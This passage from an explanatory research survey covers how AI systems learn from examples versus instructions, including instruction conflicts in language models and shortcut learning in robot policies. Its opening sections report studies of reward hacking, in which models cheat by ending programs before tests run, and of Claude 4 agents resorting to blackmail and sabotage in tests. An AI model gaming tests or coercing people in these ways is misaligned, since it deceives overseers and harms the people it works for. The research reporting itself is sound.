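A model's existing beliefs matter too. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned more broadly. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model came to defend this view, even in debates. But after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had never trained on the documents.

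A different set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an action is right. This time the model became more consequentialist when it learned to reward hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. A shop could probably use documents to teach a model an unfamiliar refund policy, but it would have more trouble persuading the model that invented excuses are honest.

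OpenAI had little success with a related method. Its researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well in difficult situations (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, 2026). The model did better on questions resembling the documents. When tested as an agent, it did no better than a model trained without the documents, or even one trained on documents about AIs that behave badly. The documents were about fictional AIs and didn't explain a spec. The later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning, and included no examples of good conduct that the documents could have explained.

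Kutasov and colleagues had better results with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which together lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

Reinforcement learning, like training on documents, can produce broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and its behaviour also improved in areas the training didn't cover.

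### Tools that nobody used

Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The lack of tools was incidental to those examples, like the fixed camera in the mug recordings. Kutasov and colleagues believe it largely explains why the models behaved well in chats but sometimes resorted to blackmail as agents. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude.

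To vary the setting, the researchers took existing training chats in which users made harmful requests and added descriptions of tools that the model could call. They also made the system prompts longer and more varied. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. When some of the chats had these additions, the model improved slightly but noticeably faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests during reinforcement learning. Because the researchers made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

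The added tools gave the model no new reason to behave well, so this improvement must have come from the change of setting. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement added to the benefits of the constitution documents and the reasoned answers.

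## When the instruction and the examples disagree

Suppose the shop that never asked for receipts on small refunds now wants one for every claim. It adds that instruction to the model's prompt but leaves the old sample replies underneath. The instruction and the examples now call for different answers to the same customer. In experiments with language models and robots, the system often follows the examples over the explicit instruction.

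### Fifty answers in the wrong language

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured this with scripted conversations. The user's first message gave an instruction for the whole conversation, such as to translate every question into Russian. The researchers then wrote between 1 and 50 assistant turns, each of which did something else, such as translating into French. The user then asked a new question, and the model wrote its own answer.

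In five versions of the test, the instruction called for a fixed phrase. For example, the user told the model to answer "USA" to everything, but every earlier answer was "EU". Eight other versions called for a fuller response, such as a translation, code or an answer in a certain tone. Across 13 models and all conversation lengths, the models followed the instruction an average of 27% of the time when it called for a fixed phrase and 43% of the time when it called for a fuller response.

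With fixed phrases, the rate ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Four models, including GPT-5.2 without reasoning, fell to 50% or lower after a single contrary turn, while Llama 3.3 still followed the instruction 95% of the time after fifty such turns. General ability doesn't explain these differences, since scores on a difficult science test did not significantly predict either rate. Training methods probably matter more. In the open model OLMo 3.1, preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, raised the rate on the fuller tasks from 4% to 22%, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not raise it further.

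*StateWise* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed 89% of its current constraints in the first turn of ordinary chats, but only 65% by the eighth. Longer conversations put more text between the instruction and the final question, which may account for some of the decline.

Camassa and Shiller acknowledge that their conversations are artificial, but similar failures occur in unscripted ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a conversation in which Qwen3 answered a Python question with a long tutorial. The user then wrote "Reflect on your response", and the model produced another tutorial in the same style. Newer models still vary widely. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) found that under a neutral prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never continued a harmful pattern in their history, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often did.

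### Varied answers, trained values and reasoning

Unlike the fixed phrases, the fuller tasks require the model to read the question, and its answers vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these two differences with two more tests on three models. In one, the model classified each question with a single word, "science" or "humanities". In the other, it ignored the question and wrote a few sentences on a set topic. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction.

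| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question in one word | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write sentences on a set topic (average of two topics) | 41% | 87% | 62% |
| Fuller tasks (average) | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, varied answers made a large difference, but reading the question made little. The researchers suggest that some attention heads specialise in copying repeated text, and that identical answers trigger them most strongly. Llama did worse with varied answers than with a fixed phrase, so the finding rests on two models. Still, a shop has some reason to worry more if its sample replies all use the same sentence than if they differ.

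Models also tend to keep to an instruction longer when it agrees with their training. On average, they followed an instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time when earlier turns said the opposite, and 18% of the time when the two phrases were swapped. The gap was small for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to say something helpful or true 87% of the time and instructions to say the opposite 6% of the time. On the fuller tasks, its gap almost disappeared, and some other models followed the instruction more often when it went against their training.

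Reasoning helped more than anything else. It raised GPT-5.2's rate on the fuller tasks from 57% to 92%, and Hermes-4 70B's from 4% to 60%. It didn't always work, though. In one case, Hermes's reasoning correctly concluded that every answer from then on should be "USA", but its next answer was "EU".

Models do not reliably predict whether they will follow the instruction. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would do so 14% of the time, but it did so 93% of the time. Asking a model for this prediction can also change how often it follows the instruction. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 41% to 14% and raised GPT-5.2's from 10% to 33%.

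### Whether following the pattern is a mistake

By the final question, the user who asked for Russian has seen as many as fifty French answers and carried on without complaint, which is some evidence that French is acceptable. Hermes reasoned this way in one conversation, concluding after 43 French translations that the request for Russian had probably been an error.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often a dissatisfied user would stay silent. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the user wanting Russian. It estimates that a user who wants Russian would let a French answer pass half the time, and that one who is happy with French would do so 95% of the time. Each silent turn then multiplies the odds in favour of Russian by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. After seven turns the odds are still 1.1 to 1 in favour of Russian, but after eight they are 1.7 to 1 against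 it.

Examples can also be a legitimate reason to doubt a written description. In the number task from Nguyen and colleagues, the description might be irrelevant, and models that reasoned relied on it less when the examples contradicted it.

However, this defence explains only part of what Camassa and Shiller found. A single silent turn is weak evidence, yet it was enough to make four models abandon the instruction at least half the time. The user's silence is also the same evidence whether the answers are identical or varied, so silence can't explain why GPT-5.2 did so much better with varied ones.

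A model that knows the earlier answers were scripted should not read anything into the user's silence about them. When Camassa and Shiller told six models in the "USA" test that the answers were scripted, five followed the instruction more often, but most still followed it less than half the time. Gemma-3 12B improved the most, from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, though this may be partly noise because there were only 15 trials per setting. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from copying rather than from a judgment about what the user wants.

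It also matters who wrote the examples. The shop chose its sample replies, so they are evidence of what it wants, and if they conflict with the instruction, either could be out of date. The assistant's earlier turns in a conversation, however, are the model's own work, so it shouldn't treat mistakes in them as changes to the user's request.

When the instruction and the examples really do conflict, the model could at least mention it, but models rarely mention conflicts, even between two written instructions. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on contradictory instructions and searched their replies for phrases that pointed out or hedged the disagreement. Of the replies that followed one of the instructions, at most 2.92% contained such a phrase.

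### One sentence against a stated rule

A single example can sometimes overturn a rule. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B rules to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", then asked it to complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the rule raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

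The researchers next inserted one sentence between the rule and the question, without explaining why it was there. When there was no rule, the sentence had almost no effect. When there was one, the effect depended on how the sentence used the words:

| Rule | "The letter eats crumbs" | "The mouse eats crumbs" |
|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means "mouse" | Rule holds | Ordinary word wins |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | Ordinary word wins | Rule weakens |

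"The letter eats crumbs" demonstrates the first rule, so it changes nothing. "The mouse eats crumbs" shows someone still calling the animal a mouse, and that was enough to make the model return to ordinary usage, even though the sentence doesn't mention letters.

Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats a rule as evidence that later text can revise. But in both reversals the winning word is the one English speakers would use anyway, so the model may just be dropping the rule. Another weakness of the test is that the rule covers how to interpret a word, but the researchers measured which word the model produced. They tested only one model, without reasoning, so the result shows that a stated rule can be fragile but not how common this is.

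Some models copy a similar example instead of applying the rule, even when the example is consistent with the rule. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts that defined word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", showed three of the four combinations on made-up words, and asked for the fourth. To describe many big wugs, a model had to combine the endings for "big" and "many", but the most similar example showed one big zud. Six models tended strongly to copy that example's endings, eight tended strongly to apply the definitions, and three were in between. Size didn't determine the outcome, since a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the definitions.

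Training could change this preference. A small model learned to apply definitions after training on documents that defined endings and then required their use. Penalising the attention heads that promoted copying did not produce the right answer, so a model that stops copying still has to learn to use the rule.

### When the scene overrides the instruction

For a robot, the scene often competes with the instruction because the demonstrations have linked that scene to a particular task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language-action models without instructions. Other researchers had fine-tuned the models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% with instructions to 69.1% without them, π0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%, and π0's from 94.2% to 18.5%. In most of LIBERO, the scene is enough to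 identify the task. In the part where one scene serves several tasks, no model completed more than about 10% of them without instructions.

A robot that can complete a task without instructions may still follow them when it has them, so the researchers built LIBERO-CF, which gives 50 new instructions in LIBERO scenes. π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of attempts and completed the new task in 13.2%. In 60.9% of attempts, it instead completed the old task it had learned in training.

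The robot could often do what the instruction said, but the object it had handled in training drew it away from the task. When Fang and colleagues removed that object from 15 of the new tasks, the three models' average success rate rose from 20% to 40%, and their rate of touching the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which policies respond to a familiar instruction with a memorised movement even when the scene requires a different one.

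### Why the instruction has so little weight

Fang and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule:

P(a|o,l) ∝ P(a|o) × P(l|a,o)

where a is an action, o is what the robot observes and l is the instruction. P(a|o) is how likely each action is in that scene, whatever the instruction. P(l|a,o) is how well the instruction fits the action.

Suppose 98% of the recordings in a kitchen show a robot arm reaching for a mug and 2% show it reaching for a bowl. Someone then tells the robot to pick up the bowl. If the policy treats that instruction as nine times as probable when the right action is to reach for the bowl as when it is to reach for the mug, the odds in favor of the bowl are 0.02 × 9 to 0.98, a probability of only 16%. With a factor of 99, the probability would be 67%. The policy therefore needs to link words to actions very strongly to overcome a lopsided set of recordings.

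Training on such recordings does little to create that link. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, show why with the same quantities that measured the dependence between camera and object:

I(l;a|v) ≤ H(l|v)

Here v is the camera image. The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the image already supplies, and the right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the policy has seen the image. If a cabinet always comes with "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too, and the words don't help a policy that has the image predict the movement. If the same scene appears equally often with two instructions, the right side is 1 bit, which is enough to choose between two actions.

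To test this, Lian and colleagues trained one model with instructions and another without. On 24 simulated household tasks, the model trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the one trained without them 44.6%. On the LIBERO scenes used for several tasks, the model trained with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time and the other 9.8%.

The first comparison shows that these household tasks hardly required instructions, so they are a poor test of whether a robot understands instructions. It doesn't show that the model trained with language ignored the language. In another simulator, whose scenes looked different from the training data, the same type of model succeeded 55.2% of the time with language and almost never without it.

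LangForce changes training to give the instruction more weight. It rewards the model when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does. This raised the success rate in the second simulator from 55.2% to 66.5% without new demonstrations.

### Amplifying the instruction

Fang and colleagues developed a correction that works while the robot is running. Counterfactual action guidance computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

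guided movement = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

where a₀ is the movement without the instruction, a₁ is the movement with it, and ω sets the strength. An ω of 1 leaves the policy as it was.

Suppose the mug is 10 centimetres to the right of the gripper and the bowl is 10 centimetres to the left. Without an instruction, the policy moves 10 centimetres right, to the mug. When told to pick up the bowl, it moves only 6 centimetres right. With an ω of 1.5, the value the researchers used for π0.5, it moves 4 centimetres right, still away from the bowl. An ω of 5 would take it to the bowl, but they found that very strong guidance made the robot's movements less accurate.

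The gains were therefore modest. On the new instructions, guidance raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the right object from 30.8% to 46.3%, and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. These figures come from a version that requires a separate policy trained without language. Deleting the instruction to compute a₀ requires no training, but raised the two rates to only 40.5% and 16.8%. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded only 2.1% of the time. On a real robot, guidance raised average success by 17.2 percentage points.

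A few more demonstrations helped at least as much. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each familiar real-world task and up to two of each alternative task in the same scenes. The table shows the model's successes in 40 attempts at four of the alternatives.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

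Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, achieved much larger gains on LIBERO-CF by adding labels to existing recordings. They studied world action models, which are robot policies built from video-generation models. They paired recorded images with alternative instructions and marked the location of the object each instruction named. They then trained the models to represent that object clearly enough for a simple linear formula to pick it out. The best model's success rate rose from 23.5% to 74.6%, and it touched the right object 89.2% of the time. In scenes left out of the labelling, it still succeeded 67.7% of the time. One of the three models improved much less, from 12.3% to 29.8%.

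Their explanation resembles the Bayesian one. The network already contains a signal for the instructed object, but a stronger signal for the familiar object outweighs it. Amplifying the instruction's signal in one model, without retraining it, raised its success rate from 3.8% to 53.0% on a subset of the tasks. In a test on a real robot, the recordings showed only a red button being pressed. When told to press the green or blue button, two of the three models always failed and the third succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts. After the extra training, all three succeeded every time.

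A robot that picks the right object may still fail to follow instructions about how to handle it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave five models a written correction after each failure and ran the attempt again. Three general-purpose models succeeded on 12.8% of these retries, compared with 11.8% when the correction gave the opposite advice and 28.2% when only the random seed was changed. LangForce, also in the study, didn't benefit from corrections either.

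Park and colleagues suspected the cause was the usual practice of giving each whole recording a single instruction. They added descriptions of the individual movements to existing recordings. After this change, when a correction specified a direction, the models moved that way about 84% of the time, compared with 53% before and 50% by chance. Task success didn't consistently improve, and the models still failed on more demanding instructions, such as following a set path around a transparent barrier.

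### Making the two signals agree

Because neither signal reliably wins, it is safest to remove the conflict before the learner meets it.

1. Check every example against the instruction whenever either one changes. The shop should rewrite its old replies to ask for a receipt, or delete them.

2. If a conversation has gone wrong, edit or delete the bad answers, or start again with the original instruction. If they have to stay, tell the model that they were mistakes, and restate the instruction near the next question. Don't leave the restating to a small model. In *StateWise*, asking the model to write out its current constraints before each answer lowered the share it kept by 21 percentage points.

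3. Put a matching instruction before each example that followed a different one. *Retcon* (2026) describes a technique that inserts an instruction before every earlier turn in a conversation, so that each turn becomes an example of following its instruction. French answers would then come after "translate into French", and the next question after "translate into Russian". This requires an automatic way to tell what each earlier answer did.

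4. Replace an outdated instruction instead of adding a correction below it. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models that Laddha and colleagues tested chose the first one 72% to 95% of the time. In separate messages, they chose it 23% to 63% of the time.

5. Record at least two tasks in every scene where a robot will have to choose between them, with the objects for both in view. Even one or two demonstrations of the rarer task are worth making.

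6. If the scene is no longer available, add to the instructions instead. Label other objects in the recorded images with the instructions that would call for them, and describe individual movements if the robot will have to take corrections.

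## Testing which task was learned

Suppose the robot puts the mug on the shelf in all twenty trials, with the camera still on the left. It may have learned to put the mug on the shelf, or to carry the mug to the upper right of the picture. Each success is equally probable under both readings, so even two hundred successes would not change the odds between them. Testing on recordings held back from training has the same weakness, which is why the brake-light rule looked nearly perfect on them.

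Popular robot benchmarks share this problem. The test tasks in LIBERO are the training tasks with barely visible changes in the objects' positions, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that couldn't read instructions and received an arbitrary code for each task instead. It scored 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% on LIBERO's four sets of tasks, within a percentage point of the best published result on three of them. A capable model would also score highly, so Jiang, Tan and colleagues conclude only that a high LIBERO score isn't enough to show general ability.

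### Building a conflict test

Conflict tests have the same design for robots and language models:

| Intended feature | Suspected incidental feature | Conflict case | Sign of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf | Its place in the picture | Film from the right | The arm moves to the upper right of the picture |
| The mug | Its usual place on the table | Swap the mug and the bowl | The gripper closes on the bowl |
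| The instruction | The usual task in that scene | Ask for the bowl | The robot picks up the mug |
| Whether a refund claim is valid | The length of the customer's message | A short, valid claim | The model refuses it |

1. List the suspects. Start with the incidental features that went together with the right action in the demonstrations, and add everything that never varied.

2. Build cases in which each suspect disagrees with the intended feature. Change one suspect at a time, and keep the required movement within what the robot has already done. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the movement was too difficult.

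3. Decide beforehand what following each feature would look like. Then record whether the system followed the intended feature, the incidental one or neither.

4. Run matching cases without the conflict. If the system fails on those too, the conflict cases can't show which feature it relies on.

5. Run enough trials, spread over different objects and starting positions.

6. Test some changes together. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes did more harm than their separate effects predicted.

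Success rates alone aren't enough for step 3, because a robot can choose the right object and then drop it. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the choice of target separately from the movement. They fine-tuned nine models on scenes that each allowed between 4 and 16 tasks, so the image alone couldn't identify the task. π0.5 had the highest average score for choosing the right target. Its average across the four kinds of scene was 92% on familiar cases, 56% when objects had swapped places, and 39% when the instruction combined familiar words in new ways. Recording several tasks in each scene makes a policy use the instruction, but evidently doesn't ensure that it can follow new instructions.

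### How many trials are enough

If a robot reaches for the right object in 42 of 200 trials, the observed rate is 21%, and the true rate plausibly lies between about 16% and 27%. With 4 successes in 20 trials, the observed rate is almost the same, but the range is 8% to 42%. These ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

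where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 0.215 ± 0.056 for the 200 trials and 0.248 ± 0.168 for the 20. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many trials. For rates near 50%, 100 trials give a margin of about 10 percentage points and 400 give about 5. If a shortcut never appears in 20 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 16%. After 200 such trials, the upper limit is about 2%.

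The formula assumes independent trials, which robot experiments rarely have. The 42 successes come from *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose 200 trials combined five tasks, 20 starting arrangements and two random seeds. In a larger test with 50 trials for each of ten objects, the same model reached the cream cheese every time, the butter in 50% of trials, the alphabet soup in 42% and the orange juice in 28%. It never reached the other six. The range of 16% to 27% therefore applies to the five tasks tested. For predicting what the robot would do with a new object, the sample size is closer to 5 than to 200, so adding objects helps more than adding repetitions.

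When comparing two versions of a system, it helps to run both from the same starting arrangements and count the trials in which only one succeeds. Published averages leave out these counts. Using the reported scores, Jiang, Tan and colleagues could establish statistical significance for only 19.8% of claimed LIBERO records.

### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO from LIBERO by changing the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the tasks themselves and the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 trials per task. Models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to nearly zero when objects moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one set of tasks with moved objects. In one example, a robot told to pick up salad dressing closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle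 used to stand. In another, replacing the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" hardly changed the robot's movement.

The researchers concluded that the models had largely memorised their training, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, notes that such failures alone don't establish memorisation. Jiang, Tan and colleagues object that the altered scenes fall outside the training data, so a lower score may only show weak generalisation. They instead draw the changes from the range that training covered. The standard test on CALVIN, another benchmark, always starts the blocks in the same positions. When they drew new positions from the training range, one model's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five.

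Recording where the robot goes partly answers the objection. An arm can miss a moved object for many reasons, but if it keeps returning to the object's old location, it is probably following a shortcut.

LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark by Fei and colleagues, has 10,030 test cases. It varies the camera, lighting, background, layout, starting pose, wording of instructions and amount of image noise. According to *DIVA* (2026), each evaluation runs every case once, so the result for each factor comes from over a thousand cases.

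Its language results show why a robustness test can't replace a conflict test. Rewording the instructions lowered success by only about 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. But a reworded instruction calls for the same action, so a policy that ignores the words will pass. On LIBERO's object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did nearly as well with a blank instruction. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction and the goal to another object in the scene, the success rate of the models they tested fell almost to zero.

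Newer models do better on these benchmarks, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, but only 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the layout changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies under 22 kinds of change made before the robot started. Average success was between 34% and 71%, and every policy lost at least 25 percentage points. Training on a benchmark's own variations can also raise scores. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied recordings, and its success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. After such training, a moved camera no longer tests how the model handles unfamiliar conditions.

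### Moving the object and changing the request

Returning to the old location is still ambiguous, because two shortcuts can lead there. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between them in six vision-language-action models. In each task, a simulated arm had to put a grocery item in a basket, and they recorded where the gripper first closed.

One test swapped the positions of the requested item and another item but kept the instruction the same. Five models closed the gripper at the requested item's old location in 796 of 800 trials and never on the item itself. π0.5 closed it at the old location in 121 of 200 trials and reached the moved item in 42. But the old location was both where the arm usually went in that scene and where the requested item had stood in training, so a robot would go there whether it ignored the instruction or used it to recall a location.

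The other test left the scene alone and requested a different item. The researchers chose scenes in which that item stood somewhere other than its training location, which gave the arm three distinct places to go:

| Model | Trials | Scene's usual target | Requested item's old location | Requested item | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
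| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed the scene. The three π models responded to the instruction, but usually went to where the named item had been in training. Moving the object would not have revealed this difference, and a simple success rate would have been close to zero for all six models.

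Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, got a different result for π0.5. When they requested another object in the same scene, the model went for the scene's usual target in 86.5% of simulated trials and 80.8% of trials on a real robot. The choice of scenes may explain part of the disagreement, though probably not all of it. The items in these simulated tasks had only two training locations, so the usual target was sometimes where the requested item had been during training. Zhang and colleagues used only scenes where the usual target was somewhere else. Differences in how the two groups trained or scored the model may also matter.

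### Blocking the instruction's two routes

π0.5 did reach some moved objects, which raises the question of whether it can find an object by name. Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much one part of a network draws on another. When an object moved, attention from its name followed it to its new place in the image. Across nine objects, this attention averaged 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, but only 0.8 times in π0. The researchers call π0.5's behaviour "Seeing Is Not Reaching".

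Attention to information doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers intervened on the attention. In π0.5, an instruction can influence movement by two routes. On the image route, the object's name passes into the parts of the network that represent the image, and from there to the part that generates movements. On the direct route, information passes straight from the instruction to the part that generates movements. The researchers blocked each route by setting its attention weights to zero, without changing the image or the instruction.

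They repeated the test with moved items. In two of the five tasks, the item now stood at another task's training location, so reaching it could have been a shortcut. A stricter count excluded those reaches, leaving 29 across the 200 trials out of a possible 120.

| Blocked route | Reached the moved item | Closed at its old location | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
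| Image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The last column counts all five tasks, so it can exceed the number of reaches.

Blocking the image route eliminated the reaches, so the model had been using its ability to find the object. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches, so that route had been pulling the arm towards the old location. In another test, with the orange juice moved, the researchers sent a different item's instruction through the direct route only. The gripper then closed at that item's training location in 16 of 50 trials, compared with none under the original instruction.

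In familiar scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Finding the object and remembering its usual place lead to the same movement in those scenes, so training did little to favor one over the other. Testing only those scenes would have made the direct route seem to hardly matter.

Blocking either route in π0 produced no reaches that counted under the stricter measure. π0 behaved much like π0.5, but it apparently couldn't find the moved object by name in the first place, so the two models need different repairs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the routes aren't perfectly separated, because the image parts can also carry information that draws the arm to a familiar place.

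### Strengthening one route and suppressing the other

The researchers turned this diagnosis into a correction that requires no retraining:

guided movement = v + a × g − b × d

where v is the movement the model predicts, g is the difference the image route makes to it, and d is the difference the direct route makes. They set a to 5 and b to 1. Counterfactual action guidance, by contrast, exaggerates the effect of the whole instruction, including its pull towards the old location. With that method, π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 trials, down from 21.

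On LIBERO-PRO's ten object tasks with moved targets, the new correction raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. When the researchers compared trials with the same starting arrangements, π0.5 reached the target in 153 trials where it had failed to without the correction, and there were no trials where it reached the target only without the correction. The researchers had chosen the correction's strength partly on these tasks, but the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in trials where neither the task nor the starting arrangement had been used to choose it. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

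The corrected robot still failed most of the moved-object trials. It never or almost never reached four of the ten items, including the barbecue sauce, whose name didn't draw attention to the right part of the image. It also did poorly when objects were moved far, reaching 17 of 246 moved more than 30 centimetres in one set of scenes, up from none. RSS, a method that does require training, reached 78.8% of the moved targets on the ten object tasks and completed 54.8% of the trials. All these results come from simulation with a single robot arm.

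### When accuracy hides an ignored instruction

A language model can also appear to follow instructions because the usual answer happens to be the requested one. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five Qwen3.5 models the same questions under two instructions. One asked for the normal answer. The other asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a sum. They then calculated

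failure rate = P(normal answer under the changed instruction | correct under the normal one)

The condition matters because a model that can't solve a problem will rarely give the correct answer, so it could seem to be following an instruction not to give it. The table shows results averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Model size (parameters) | Reading questions: accuracy | Failure rate | Film reviews: accuracy | Failure rate |
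|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 89.1% | 36.8% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 8.6% |

The 2-billion-parameter model answered 81.1% of the reading questions correctly when asked to, and 80.6% correctly when told to choose a wrong answer. The first score alone would not reveal the problem. Larger models generally followed the changed instruction more often. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, the largest model was the most accurate but had a failure rate of 17.7%, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

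Wording also made a large difference. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. A conflict test with only one wording could therefore make the same model seem to obey reliably or hardly at all. The study covers a single model family with reasoning off, so its percentages may not apply to other models.

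### Testing a fine-tuned model on other subjects

To test whether its refund model learned the employee's habit of inventing excuses, the shop could write questions about deliveries, repairs and matters unrelated to shopping where the honest answer differs from the convenient one. For example, a customer might ask why a parcel is late when the order record in the prompt shows that the shop forgot to send it.

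The shop should test its model with both a plain prompt and a prompt laid out like the refund examples. It should give the same prompts to the original model and to a copy fine-tuned on honest replies. If only the model trained on the employee's replies makes excuses, those replies probably caused them. Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them.

Rare habits take many questions to detect. If the model invents an excuse in 1% of its answers, 100 independent answers have a 37% chance of containing no invented excuses, and 300 have a 5% chance. As with the robot's objects, 300 different questions are more informative than 30 questions asked ten times each.

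### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A conflict test can only detect a shortcut that somebody thought to test for. If every mug recording took place in daylight, the robot could pass all the camera tests and still fail in the evening. Large benchmarks have the same limit. LIBERO-Plus generates its thousands of cases automatically, but people chose the seven factors it varies.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can suggest other cues to test. Jiang, Cao and colleagues compared the internal states of robot policies before and after fine-tuning, and found that the states were grouped mainly by object before and mainly by scene after. A developer who saw this shift would have reason to test whether the scene overrides the instruction. However, the researchers could also identify the requested object from the internal state with high accuracy, even though the arm usually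 went to a different one. Finding a feature inside a model therefore doesn't show that the feature controls the model's behaviour. Blocking a route, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence, but someone still has to choose which route to block.

Part of the search can be automated. A language model can propose incidental features from a sample of the demonstrations. This seems worthwhile because a language model predicted the side effects of training data better than researchers did in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. A robot's operator can also vary many features at random, log them all and use software to find those that predict failure. Some irrelevant features will appear to matter by chance. With 20 of them and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Each feature the search finds therefore needs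 its own conflict test on new trials.

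## Recovering the goal and asking about what was left open

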